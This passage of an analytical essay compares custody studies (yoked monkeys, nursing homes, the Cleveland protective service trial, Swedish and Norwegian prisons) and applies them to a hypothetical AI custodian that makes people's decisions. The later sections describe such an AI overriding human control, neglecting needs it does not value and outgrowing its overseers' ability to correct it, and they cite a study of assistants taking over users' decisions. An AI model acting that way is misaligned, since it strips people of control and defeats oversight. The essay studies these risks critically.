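Housing the monkeys in peer groups also makes it unclear how much control each one had. A treat arrived when any monkey in a master group worked the device. If one confident monkey usually did this, its three companions got most of their treats without doing anything, much like the yoked monkeys. The companions may still have benefited from living in a group that had control. If they gained little, the average for the master groups understates how much the monkey that worked the device benefited from control.

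The master monkeys' boldness with a robot also doesn't show that they had better lives. They had learned that handling strange objects can produce food, so they would have had a reason to explore a playroom full of them even if they felt no better day to day than the yoked monkeys. The masters could also tell when a treat was coming, since they caused it, so the experiment doesn't separate control from predictability. The yoked monkeys had never had control to lose. An adult who has run her own life for decades might suffer much more from losing control than they did from never having it, or she might draw on confidence that a yoked infant never had the chance to build.

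Identical deliveries don't amount to identical care either, because timing matters. A master monkey works for food when it is hungry and for a treat when it wants one. Its yoked counterpart gets the same food at the same moment, when it may be asleep or full. Similarly, a nurse who brings a drink when her patient is thirsty gives much better care than one who brings it whenever the patient next door asks for one. Part of the yoked monkeys' timidity may therefore come from receiving things at times unrelated to what they needed or wanted, and an attentive custodian could avoid that part.

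The dead device could matter too. A monkey that keeps trying a lever to no effect may learn that effort is pointless, or simply get frustrated, and a monkey with no lever would do neither. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by raising some groups with working devices, some with dead ones and some with none, and adding groups whose keeper watches each monkey and brings food when it seems to want it. If the monkeys with the attentive keeper turned out as bold as the masters, responsive care would explain most of the masters' boldness. If they were still more fearful than the masters, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to anything except the missing control.

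## Judging custody where care is good and control is low

Even attentive care can do harm if caregivers take over tasks that someone could manage alone, or move her somewhere safer that she didn't choose. It can also do a lot of good, especially for people who were in danger before anyone took charge of them. Evidence for both comes from a puzzle experiment in a nursing home, a social-work trial in Cleveland, and Swedish and Norwegian prisons.

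### Help with a puzzle

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer, the psychologist behind the Connecticut study, published a small trial on the effects of helping nursing home residents with a task. They randomly assigned 72 residents to get extensive help with a puzzle, encouragement but no help, or no contact. When residents later tried the puzzle alone, those who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

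Both of these groups had a visitor, some attention and a puzzle to work on, so company and activity can't explain the difference between them. The no-contact group is less informative, because comparing it with either of the others would mix the effect of help with the effects of attention and practice.

The residents who got help may have done worse because they had placed fewer pieces themselves, or because so much help convinced them that they couldn't do the puzzle. A resident could make up for lost practice with a few more attempts, but a belief that she can't cope might spread to tasks nobody has helped her with. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same number of unaided attempts and adding help for only some.

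If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 residents, so a significant result probably exaggerates the effect. The trial also measured one unimportant skill rather than how residents felt about their lives. It is still one of the few experiments on older people to test whether too much help causes harm.

### How staff can reward dependence

The psychologist Margret Baltes observed how residents and staff interacted during ordinary care. Staff tended to respond when residents needed or accepted help with tasks such as dressing, and to ignore them when they did these tasks themselves.

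Even kind staff can end up doing things for residents that residents could do themselves. Suppose a resident takes 20 minutes to dress, and a care assistant can dress her in five. An assistant with eight such residents to get to breakfast needs 40 minutes if she dresses them all, but 160 if she stays with each one while they dress themselves. She could leave them to dress alone, but then they would have no company. A resident who sees few people all day may well prefer five minutes of help and conversation to 20 minutes of dressing alone.

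Her ability then declines because she doesn't use it. Her joints stiffen and she slows down, which gives the assistant a better reason to take over. If she lost 3 percent of her remaining ability each month (an invented figure), she would have 91 percent of it after three months, 69 percent after a year and 33 percent after three years. A 12-week trial could easily miss this decline.

Baltes thought dependent residents still had some power. A resident who can bring someone to her room by needing help has some control over whether she has company. But she loses her ability to manage alone, and she has this control only as long as staff respond.

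Observation can't prove that staff cause the dependence, since they have good reasons to attend to frail residents and leave fit ones alone. The puzzle trial supports the causal claim, but only for one small task. Attentive care doesn't have to make people dependent. Hospital staff can set up a ward so that older patients keep washing and dressing themselves, and there is some evidence that fewer of these patients go on to long-term care.

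### Protection that leads to a nursing home

The Benjamin Rose Institute, a Cleveland charity for older people, tested a much more powerful kind of help between 1964 and 1966. *The Past and Future of Home- and Community-Based Long-Term Care* (Weissert, Cready and Pawelak, 1988) includes the trial in its review of such programmes. The clients lived in the community, had no relative or friend to look after them, and were mentally unable to look after themselves or their interests properly.

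The institute randomly assigned 76 people to its protective service and 88 to a control group. Clients got a case manager, who could arrange home aides, money, legal advice, and medical or psychiatric assessments. The service could also arrange a guardian or a place in a protective setting, so it combined attentive care with a means of taking control away from clients.

In the first year, 20 percent of the control group used a nursing home. The figure for the protected group was 14 percentage points higher, or 34 percent. Weissert and colleagues don't give a significance test, but the standard error is easy to calculate:

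√(0.34 × 0.66/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/88) = 0.069

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.5 to 27.5 points, which barely excludes zero. The increase is probably real, because placement was one of the services offered. A case manager who visits a confused woman living alone will notice the unlit gas and the unpaid bills, and may decide she isn't safe there. If nobody visits, she stays where she is, which could be better or worse for her.

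By contrast, 18 of the 22 other programmes in the review with comparable figures recorded less nursing home use among the people they helped. Only two others recorded an appreciable increase, and both deliberately used nursing homes to shorten hospital stays. In a second Benjamin Rose trial, which began in 1966, home aides helped patients leaving a rehabilitation hospital with housework, personal care and outings. In the first year, 8 percent of the 50 patients with an aide used a nursing home, compared with 28 percent of the 50 without one.

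The aides' patients had just completed rehabilitation and were probably more capable than the protective service's clients, so the two trials aren't cleanly comparable. But the contrast between them counts against the idea that any substantial help makes people dependent enough to need an institution. It may matter more whether the helper's job is to keep someone at home or to decide whether she can stay there.

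Later evidence on protective services looks more alarming but is harder to interpret. *Adult protective service use and nursing home placement* (2002) followed 2,812 older people in New Haven, Connecticut, for nine years. Of those referred to the state's protective service for self-neglect, 69 percent later entered a nursing home, compared with 32 percent of people who had no contact with the service. After adjusting for health, disability and social circumstances, the researchers estimated that referral for self-neglect multiplied the rate of entry by 5.2.

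In the Cleveland trial, the protective service multiplied the rate of entry by only about 1.9 (calculated from the 34 and 20 percent). The two studies covered different services and decades, but a more basic reason for the gap is their comparison groups. Everyone in the Cleveland trial needed protection, including the control group, whereas the New Haven study compared people in trouble with people who mostly weren't. Much of the New Haven figure of 5.2 therefore probably reflects who gets referred.

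The Cleveland trial became notorious for a different result, a higher death rate in the protected group. The trial had 164 people, so only a large difference in deaths would mean much. If about a fifth of each group would have died in the first year anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points in either direction.

Relocation, which people have blamed for the deaths, could explain them only if moving were extremely dangerous. The service sent about 14 more people in every 100 to a nursing home. For these moves alone to have caused 7 more deaths in every 100, half of the extra entrants would have had to die because they moved. Losing control could have harmed more people, including clients who stayed at home under a guardian, but the trial can't isolate this effect because it had no group that lost control without also getting new services. The best explanation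 for the extra deaths is chance, which may have made the protected group sicker from the start.

### Longer stays in Swedish prisons

In July 1993 Sweden increased the share of a sentence that prisoners had to serve from half to two-thirds for sentences of 4 to 12 months. In January 1999 it did the same for sentences of two years or more. Sentences in between changed partly in 1993 and partly in 1999. A man sentenced to 12 months would therefore serve about six months if convicted in early 1993, but about eight if convicted that autumn.

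Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2020), in *The Health Effects of Prison*, compared people who received the same sentence under the old and new rules. They studied 46,815 sentences of 4 to 48 months. The reforms added an average of 46 days to time served, and they found no sign that judges had shortened sentences to compensate. The comparison is more convincing because the reforms took effect on two dates. An improving economy in 1994, for example, would also have affected people with longer sentences, whose release dates didn't change until 1999.

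The table shows how many people had died at various times after release, and how much the reforms changed that percentage.

| Years after release | Died of any cause | Effect, in points | Died by suicide | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | −0.31 | 0.13% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2.7% | −0.53 | 0.22% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 4.0% | −0.45 | 0.34% | −0.27 |
| 10 | 13% | −0.55 | 1.0% | −0.38 |

None of the four effects on all deaths is significant at the 5 percent level. After ten years, the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points fewer deaths to 0.6 points more. The abstract of the published version, Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2022), still reports that longer stays reduced the risk of death. But the article calls the reduction for the whole sample "not quite significant", in a passage quoted in the economics blog post *The health effects of Swedish prisons* (2023).

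The evidence on suicide is stronger. The effects after two and three years are significant at the 5 percent level, while those after one and ten years are significant only at the 10 percent level. After three years, longer stays had prevented about 27 suicides for every 10,000 people released.

Hjalmarsson and Lindquist describe these effects as reductions of 79 percent after three years and 38 percent after ten. They divide each effect by the average suicide rate in the whole sample, but most of the sample had already served under the stricter rules. The average exposure to the reforms was 0.7, so the three-year suicide rate under the old rules was roughly:

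0.34 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.53 percent

Dividing 0.27 by 0.53 gives a reduction of about 51 percent, and the same correction for ten years gives about 30 percent. These are still large reductions for 46 days.

Hjalmarsson and Lindquist got similar results whether they counted deaths from the day of release or from the first day in prison. Counting only from release could make prison look too good, since it ignores people who die inside, but the reforms had no significant effect on deaths in custody.

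### Who benefited

Deaths from all causes fell most clearly among people who had never been in prison before. Their risk of dying fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year after release and 1.6 points in the first two years. The risk also fell significantly early on among people under 33 and people who had worked in the previous three years.

Some of these results could be due to chance. The study reports 60 effects on overall mortality for various subgroups, and we would expect three to be significant at the 5 percent level even if the reforms did nothing. Eight were significant, and all eight were reductions. Chance alone would usually produce fewer, but the subgroups overlap, so the eight results aren't independent.

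The fall in suicides came mainly from people who had been in a psychiatric ward during the five years before prison. Yet their overall death rate didn't fall significantly, partly because suicide causes only a small share of deaths. Longer stays also seem to have made drug and alcohol offenders more likely to die by violence after release. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist suggest that the extra time in prison may have widened their drug networks.

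### Treatment or confinement

Hjalmarsson and Lindquist think health care is the main reason for the benefits. Swedish prisons examine every new prisoner, have nurses on call every day, and plan each person's work, education and treatment. Among 37,054 people who entered prison between 2009 and 2013, those with longer sentences saw doctors, nurses and psychologists more often. More than 80 percent of those with sentences over two years completed at least one treatment programme.

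This is weaker evidence than the comparison of deaths, because these prisoners entered at least a decade after the reforms and anyone who stays longer has more chances to see a nurse. But it shows how a few extra weeks could matter. The longer version of a 12-step addiction course was open only to people who would serve at least eight months. A man with a 12-month sentence qualifies if he serves two-thirds of it, but would fall two months short if he served only half.

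Confinement may also protect people without any treatment. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist cite a study from Ohio by Norris and colleagues, in which convicted people who weren't sent to prison were more likely to die than those in prison. The extra deaths came mainly from homicide and overdose. Part of the benefit of custody may therefore come from the loss of control itself, because people who can't leave prison can't easily buy heroin or meet someone outside who wants to kill them.

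Losing the power to leave can save a person's life even if he hates it, which complicates the division between good care and harmful loss of control. How often it saves lives depends on what people would have done outside, so the benefit should be much smaller for someone with a safe home and no addiction.

### The lives that prison replaced

More than 20 percent of the Swedish sample had been in a psychiatric ward in the five years before prison. Only about 14 percent had a job in the first November after release. Twelve percent died by age 50, compared with 3 percent of demographically similar Swedes.

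Deaths inside and outside prison can also be compared roughly. Fifty-three people with sentences of 4 to 48 months died in prison. The average stay was 185 days, so the sample spent about 23,700 years there in total, and the death rate was:

53 / 23,700 = 0.22 percent a year

In the first year after release, 1.4 percent died, about six times as many as in prison. The months after release are unusually dangerous, and prisons may release some people who are close to death, so the ratio exaggerates how protective prison is. But ordinary life was clearly very risky for many of these people.

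In the earlier invented example, people with good care but no control scored higher than free people with poor care, even though losing control had lowered their scores by 7 points. The Swedish results are ambiguous in the same way, because longer stays brought more care as well as more confinement. To measure the harm from lost control, researchers would need to offer some people the same nurses, medication and courses after an earlier release.

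The study also compares a longer prison stay with a shorter one, so both groups lost their liberty. Both also knew when they would be released. Someone with a fixed release date can treat the extra weeks as an interruption to his life, which he couldn't do if custody were permanent.

The data also don't show how anyone felt during those weeks. Most prisoners would surely have accepted release 46 days earlier, and most Swedes who could serve a short sentence at home with an electronic tag applied to do so. They may have underestimated how much prison would help their health, but they may also have been right that it would be bad for them in ways death records don't capture.

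Sweden spends more on each prisoner than any other country, according to Hjalmarsson and Lindquist. The blog post's sensible conclusion is that their results are about Swedish prisons, and that other countries can't expect longer stays alone to make prisoners healthier.

### Mental health in Norway

Bhuller, Khoury and Løken (2023), in *Prison, Mental Health, and Family Spillovers*, used Norwegian records of visits to health-care professionals for mental health problems, a measure closer to wellbeing than mortality is. Prisoners have far more of these problems than other people, but Bhuller and colleagues call that correlation misleading because they find that prison reduced such visits.

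They reached this result in two ways, which Khoury describes in a summary of the work. They followed defendants before and after the court's decision, and they compared defendants whose cases were randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient judges. Emanuel and colleagues used the second method with physicians in Pennsylvania. In both studies, it applies only to borderline cases.

The two studies point in opposite directions, since hospitalisation in Pennsylvania seemed to harm borderline patients, but they don't contradict each other. Most of the Pennsylvania patients stayed for five days or less, which was long enough to miss work but left little time for treatment. *Prisons and mental health* (2025), the American Economic Association's short account of the Norwegian research, describes a correctional system that aims at rehabilitation. The effect of custody seems to depend a good deal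 on what happens during it and on what people return to.

Visits are an imperfect measure of mental health. A man may see a psychologist less often after prison because he feels better or because he has stopped trusting professionals. Bhuller and colleagues tested for this and think a change in willingness to seek care is unlikely to explain the results, which lasted long after release.

Prisoners' families benefited too, especially spouses, and child protection services became involved less often. Spouses didn't receive the prison's health care, so its direct effect can't explain their improvement. They may have had an easier life while the prisoner was away, or he may have been easier to live with when he came back. In either case, custody will look better in an assessment that includes its benefits to other people than in one that covers only the person in custody.

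### Suicide in Nordic prisons

The psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues compared prisons internationally and found high suicide rates in Nordic ones, which seems to be evidence against these results. If well-funded prisons have many suicides, perhaps good care can't make up for captivity.

But a country that imprisons few people may imprison a more troubled group. Sweden's incarceration rate has ranged from 53 to 79 per 100,000 inhabitants over three decades, about a tenth of the American rate. Imagine two countries that each imprison the same 40 very troubled people per 100,000 inhabitants, whose yearly suicide rate in prison is 200 per 100,000. All other prisoners have a rate of 40. One country imprisons 70 people per 100,000 inhabitants and the other 700:

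Few prisoners: (40 × 200 + 30 × 40) / 70 = 131

Many prisoners: (40 × 200 + 660 × 40) / 700 = 49

The first country's prison suicide rate is more than two and a half times the second's, although each kind of prisoner has the same risk of suicide in both.

It is less certain whether this explains the Nordic rates. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist cite research in which more than half of Swedish prisoners had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, most often for substance abuse. About half of American prisoners have a known history of mental health problems. These figures don't suggest a big difference between the two populations, but they come from different kinds of records and don't measure how ill people were.

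A better comparison would follow the same people in prison and after release. In the Swedish sample, 130 per 100,000 died by suicide in the first year after release. Suicide was not the main cause of the 53 deaths in prison. If it caused a quarter of them, the suicide rate in prison would have been about 56 per 100,000 a year, less than half the rate in the first year after release.

The figure for prison leaves out people awaiting trial, who may be at much higher risk of suicide. Someone just arrested may be cut off from his family and not know how long he will be held, whereas a sentenced prisoner in Sweden gets a plan within his first week, with a clear end date. If suicides are concentrated among people awaiting trial, a high national rate may have more to do with shock and uncertainty than with long custody under good care.

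### Better health and less practice

Care can protect people's health while taking away their practice at looking after themselves. Swedish prisoners aren't allowed to manage their own medication, so staff give them every dose. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist suggest this helps some people take their medicine properly. But a man who has taken a pill each morning because a guard handed it to him hasn't learned to remember it, and he has to start remembering it himself the day he leaves.

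There is little sign that people coped worse after release from longer stays, as we would expect if the stays had made them much less capable. People under the new rules were 2.9 percentage points less likely to be back in prison within a year, from an average of 39 percent. They were also 2.3 points more likely to have a job in the first November after release, although this advantage had gone by the following November.

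However, these measures of independence are crude, because they don't show whether someone can cook, keep a budget or get himself to a doctor. Also, 46 days is a short time to lose a skill. At the invented rate of 3 percent a month, a prisoner would lose less than 5 percent of his ability in the extra weeks, and he could practise again after release. A nursing home resident, by contrast, may have someone dress her every morning for the rest of her life.

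So good care can outweigh the harms of custody on outcomes such as suicide, at least for people whose lives outside were dangerous. People in long-term care may still become more dependent, however. Researchers could detect this by regularly asking residents to wash, dress or sort their tablets without help, and comparing the results with those of similar people who still do these things for themselves. The tests would have to continue for years, because in the first few months a resident who has lost the habit of doing these tasks looks much the same as one who has lost the ability.

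## Applying the findings to an AI custodian

The people in the studies so far lived under nurses, prison officers, psychiatrists and orphanage staff, usually for a limited time. None lived under an AI that made their decisions. Using their results to predict life under an AI custodian is a case of transport, which means using an effect from one population or setting to predict the outcome in another.

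### Reweighting results for a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain transport with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group and average these results using New York's ages. With z for age and a star for New York, the formula is:

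P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The left side gives the chance of outcome y if everyone in New York received treatment x. The right side combines the results for each age from the Los Angeles trial with the age distribution from New York's records, so nobody has to run a second trial. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points of wellbeing for people under 60 and 4 points for older people. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are under 60, the average effect there is 8.2 points. If only 40 percent of people in New York are under 60, the average effect there is 6.4 points.

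For an AI custodian, z would describe the conditions people live in, such as how good their care is, how long they go without control and whether they can leave. In the invented example used throughout, losing control costs 7 points under good care and 20 under poor care. If 95 percent of an AI's wards got good care, reweighting would give:

0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 20 = 7.65 points

This figure is too low if people are neglected because they have lost control. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the basic formula is wrong when the treatment changes z. For example, if a drug affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol, researchers have to use the cholesterol levels that people in the new city would have on the drug. Likewise, they have to use the care that people would get after losing control.

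Suppose the custodian neglects a share q of its wards. Their average score is 68 × (1 − q) + 40 × q, or 68 − 28q. Free people with good care score 75, so the average loss is:

75 − (68 − 28q) = 7 + 28q

| Share of wards neglected | Average loss | Part of the loss due to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 0% |
| 5% | 8.4 | 17% |
| 25% | 14.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 21.0 | 67% |

If the custodian neglected half its wards, the basic formula would give a loss of only 13.5 points, because it compares the wards with free people who are neglected just as often.

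Free life with good care is a high standard for comparison, since many free people don't have it. If a share p of free people get poor care, their average falls by 15p and the loss becomes 7 + 28q − 15p. Even a custodian that neglected nobody would leave people worse off on average unless p exceeded 7/15, or about 47 percent. If half of free people got poor care, the custodian would have to neglect fewer than 2 percent of its wards to match their average. In this example, custody helps only where free life is going badly for many people, as it was for many of the Swedish prisoners.

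### A combination nobody has studied

The formula requires a measured effect for every combination of conditions in the new setting. Statisticians call this requirement positivity or overlap. Under the AI custodian, almost everyone would permanently have excellent care and no say in anything, and everyone else would be in the same position. No human study covers that combination of conditions. Patients under community treatment orders decided how to spend their days, Swedish prisoners had release dates, and nursing home residents have relatives who are free.

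More data from the same places wouldn't solve this. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) points out that any experiment's results apply to a population made up of the kinds of people who could have taken part. Recording more facts about the participants doesn't enlarge that population.

In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) compare three ways of dealing with such a gap. They used data from a trial that texted people an offer of either a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections or a test at a walk-in clinic. They deleted the women from the data, then tried to predict the result for a simulated clinic where 57 percent of patients were women. Among the men, 53 percent of those offered a kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21 percent of those offered a walk-in test.

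The researchers could restrict the prediction to men, but the clinic also has to decide what to offer women. The researchers could assume that women respond as men do, which may be false. Or they could use outside knowledge to choose a plausible range for women's responses and include that uncertainty in the prediction.

All three options are possible for an AI custodian. Restricting the question would give an estimate for temporary, partial losses of control. Assuming no difference would leave the 7 points unchanged. To use outside knowledge, let d be the extra harm when the loss of control is total, permanent and shared. The average loss is then 7 + d + 28q. Suppose the best available evidence shows only that d is between −5 and 20. It could be negative if people feel less ashamed when everyone is a ward. If 5 percent of wards are neglected (q = 0.05), the average loss would be between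 3.4 and 28.4 points.

That range is nearly useless for planning, but a single figure of 8.4 would be worse. Zivich and colleagues point out that assuming no difference is no more cautious than modelling one, because it means being certain that d is zero. Their own method did well partly because they could take accurate values for women from the data they had deleted, and no equivalent data exist for AI custody.

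*Anchors Away* (2026), a paper on comparing treatments across separate trials, states two further assumptions that would probably fail here. The first is that the treatment is the same in every setting, but losing control to a nurse may differ from losing it to a machine. The second is that each person's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to other people. A patient at a tribunal can bring her brother to speak for her, but he may be unable to help if he has lost control too.

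Pearl and Bareinboim suggest drawing a causal diagram and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. If an AI custodian changed only how often people were neglected, researchers could put the new value of q into the calculation and keep everything else. If it also changed how people respond to losing control, the 7 points would change too, and reweighting could not correct for that.

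### What an AI custodian could do better

Attention is scarce in institutions. In Bucharest, for example, each caregiver had about 12 children. An AI could watch over everyone at once and talk to anyone who wanted to. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) includes a "benevolent dictator" among its possible futures and argues that keeping humans happy or well would probably take a sufficiently advanced AI very little effort. If so, evidence from understaffed institutions overstates how badly people would fare under an AI custodian. But needing little effort removes only one reason for neglecting people, and people may not find an AI's company a full substitute for a friend's.

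An AI could also be more skilled than human staff. When Danish nursing homes lost nurses, more residents died of illnesses that a hospital could have treated. A custodian that monitored everyone's breathing and temperature and interpreted the readings correctly would catch many of these illnesses. Evidence from such homes therefore overstates how many residents would die under a competent custodian.

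The yoked monkeys were fed at times that suited another animal, and nursing home residents often eat and wash at times set by the staff rota. An AI could also tailor care to the individual, for example by learning that a woman likes supper at nine and sleeps until ten. Part of the benefit would come from giving her some control over her routine, but she would keep that control only while the AI went along with her wishes.

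An AI also doesn't get tired or run short of time, so it could let people dress themselves rather than make them dependent by dressing them. Evidence from institutions probably overstates the risk of everyday lapses in an AI's patience and attention, but it may understate the risk of rare, large failures. If one nurse misses a symptom, the nurse on the next shift may notice it, whereas many copies of the same AI could all miss it.

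Finally, an AI might look after people in their own homes. Swedish offenders who served short sentences at home did better at work than they would have in prison, so evidence from people who were both confined and moved overstates the harm of custody at home. The advantage of staying at home would be smaller if the AI had also taken over most people's jobs.

### Safeguards that would be missing

Some nursing home residents can move out, and most of the involuntary patients in Pennsylvania went home within five days, but nobody could leave the AI custodian. People who can leave, or soon will, have kept some control, so evidence from institutions gives too hopeful a picture of life under the custodian. Preventing people from leaving also removes the pressure for better care that Hirschman described.

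The lack of an end date probably has the same effect, because nobody could treat custody as an interruption to their life. But this difference is less certain, because some people might settle into a permanent arrangement more easily than a temporary one.

Human institutions also have inspectors, courts and managers who can overrule the staff. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such oversight works only if the overseers are capable enough to monitor, challenge and override those they oversee. Central banks set policy independently, for example, but legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they might keep the legal power to overrule it without being able to use it. Changing the rules or replacing officials, the usual remedies for a badly run institution, would not close that gap in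 ability. Relying on evidence from inspected institutions would therefore lead us to overestimate how quickly anyone would discover and correct neglect by such an AI.

An AI's wards would also have no free people to appeal to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on people. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and if AI could do that work, the government would have less reason to consider what people want. Similarly, a nursing home needs care assistants, who can refuse an order or call a journalist. The evidence from institutions again looks too hopeful, because even the worst institutions in these studies depended on people outside.

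### When everyone has the same status

Stigma may be the clearest case in which evidence from institutions overstates the likely harm of an AI custodian. If every human were a ward, no employer could prefer an applicant who had never been one. People would also have less reason to expect rejection, an expectation central to modified labelling theory.

But something like stigma from staff could continue, because an AI that had learned to distrust human judgement might dismiss people's complaints. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people could never be the equals of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. He applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's test that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. By that test, everyone under the AI would have low status, even if they were all equal to one another.

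Shared status also makes the harm harder to measure. People may judge their lives partly by comparison with others, so they could report higher wellbeing when nobody around them is free. After a few generations, nobody would remember being free. A steady wellbeing score of 68 might then mean that people were content, or only that they had never known anything else.

### Why competence does not settle q

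Lack of time or knowledge often leads human staff to neglect people they want to help. A competent AI could remove those causes, but it would still neglect any need that it didn't value, because competence is the ability to achieve aims, whatever they are.

Suppose the custodian's aims covered health, safety and reported mood, but gave no weight to friendship. It might separate two friends because their quarrels raised their blood pressure, and greater skill would make it better at keeping them apart. Or its idea of a good life might suit most people but leave out 5 percent, perhaps those with an unusual religion or a strong wish to be alone. Its wards would then lose 8.4 points on average, but the neglected 5 percent would score 40, 35 points below free life with good care.

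*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) defines a friendly AI as one that is generally well disposed to people but may have some goals that differ from theirs, which leaves room for some neglect. Sparrow adds that permanently fixing an AI's motives to stop it turning hostile would increase the risk that its idea of people's interests drifted away from their own. If the share of neglected wards started at 5 percent and rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 50 percent after 45 years. By then, the average loss would have risen from 8.4 to 21 points without the AI becoming any less competent.

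Developers could try to prevent this by building an AI that kept asking people what they wanted and changed its plans accordingly. That would probably reduce neglect a good deal. But if people's answers could reliably change what the AI did, they would have regained some control and would no longer be in the custody described here. If the AI could ignore their answers, their protection would still depend on its aims.

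### Good care and dependence on goodwill

Some people expect good care to remove most of the harm, and in the invented example it would remove 28 of the 35 points. Real studies offer some support for this. Orphans fared about equally well in institutions and families when the quality of care was similar, and several more months of light psychiatric supervision did no dramatic harm. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said he would like humans to be AI's family pet and "be taken care of all the time".

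Sparrow thinks being a pet is the problem. He draws on Pettit's republican theory, in which someone is unfree if another party can interfere in her choices at will, even if it never does. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes this as a third view of freedom, separate from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's negative and positive liberty. Negative liberty means nobody is stopping a person from acting. On the republican view, a pet allowed anywhere in the house isn't free, because the owner can shut the door at any time.

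Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. Luck also imagines decadent humans planning to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury, and argues that an AI that could stop them would be better than one that couldn't act against human wishes. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons, much as parents can overrule their children.

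This reply gives less support to the custodian considered here than it may seem to. Luck's AI would leave people as free as it could and step in when that was right, while this custodian makes people's decisions every day. The case for letting an AI prevent an atrocity doesn't justify letting it choose people's jobs. Children also grow up, and Luck accepts that power over children may be justified where the same power over adults isn't. He doesn't claim that a friendly AI would be good, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

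Sparrow's argument also combines a claim about wellbeing with a moral one. He predicts that people would try to please the AI, as pets please their owners, and might live in fear that their luck would run out. Such effects would add to the 7 points, and they have a human parallel in the Florida nursing home residents who didn't dare complain. But even if decades of reliable kindness ended the fear, Sparrow would still call people unfree. That objection is part of the moral dispute over whether welfare is enough, which wellbeing scores can't settle.

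His theory also makes no distinction between an AI that could interfere but never does and one that decides everything. The difference matters a lot for predicting wellbeing. People living beside an AI that never interfered would still make their own decisions, though they couldn't be sure of keeping that power, whereas people under the custodian would have already lost it.

### What people hand over to AI now

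Krook expects people to give up control voluntarily, one decision at a time. He argues that as AI improves, people will have to choose between letting it decide and deciding for themselves with worse results. Studying how people use current AI assistants can show whether they have started to give up control in this way.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. AI models removed conversations with little relevance and rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

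The researchers looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over decisions and actions that should express her own values. They called this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written for her.

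| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis | about 0.3% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software. Some users sent AI-written romantic messages word for word, and others asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the AI.

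The user ratings are more relevant to custody. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, possibly because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

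One explanation is that people enjoy handing over decisions until something goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a lasting wish to defer, which would fit the nursing home residents who willingly relied on staff. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that returned the decision to them. In either case, a custodian that judged its work by users' approval could take over more and more decisions without noticing a problem.

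Training may not correct this. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Selecting the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant took over.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

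The study provides little evidence about control as defined here. Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered if her beliefs are false or if her judgements and actions don't fit her values, however many options she has. They say that even a prisoner could be empowered in this sense, so their measure is closer to autonomy than to control. They also didn't measure users' wellbeing or compare users with people who didn't use AI.

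### Assistants that people can switch off

Someone who asks Claude what to write to her boyfriend can ignore the answer, close the window or ask a friend. She keeps every kind of control that the custodian would take away, including the ability to leave. Even a user who asks the AI's permission for everything gave it that authority and can take it back. Evidence from assistants therefore shows how people delegate decisions, but can't be used to estimate the harm of having no choice.

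The difference could shrink, though. Some users in the Claude study were distressed by message limits and said they couldn't get through the day without the assistant. Krook also expects institutions to favour AI decisions over human ones. If employers, banks and clinics dealt only with people's AI assistants, anyone could still switch theirs off, but they would lose a lot by doing so.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that developers build AI to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm. They count health, purpose and close relationships as parts of flourishing, and warn that such systems could become paternalistic if they steered people towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. To prevent this, they want users and communities to choose the goals. A man who asks an AI to hold him to a diet has consented to its guidance, but an AI that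 sets the diet itself and enforces it has imposed its own goal on him.

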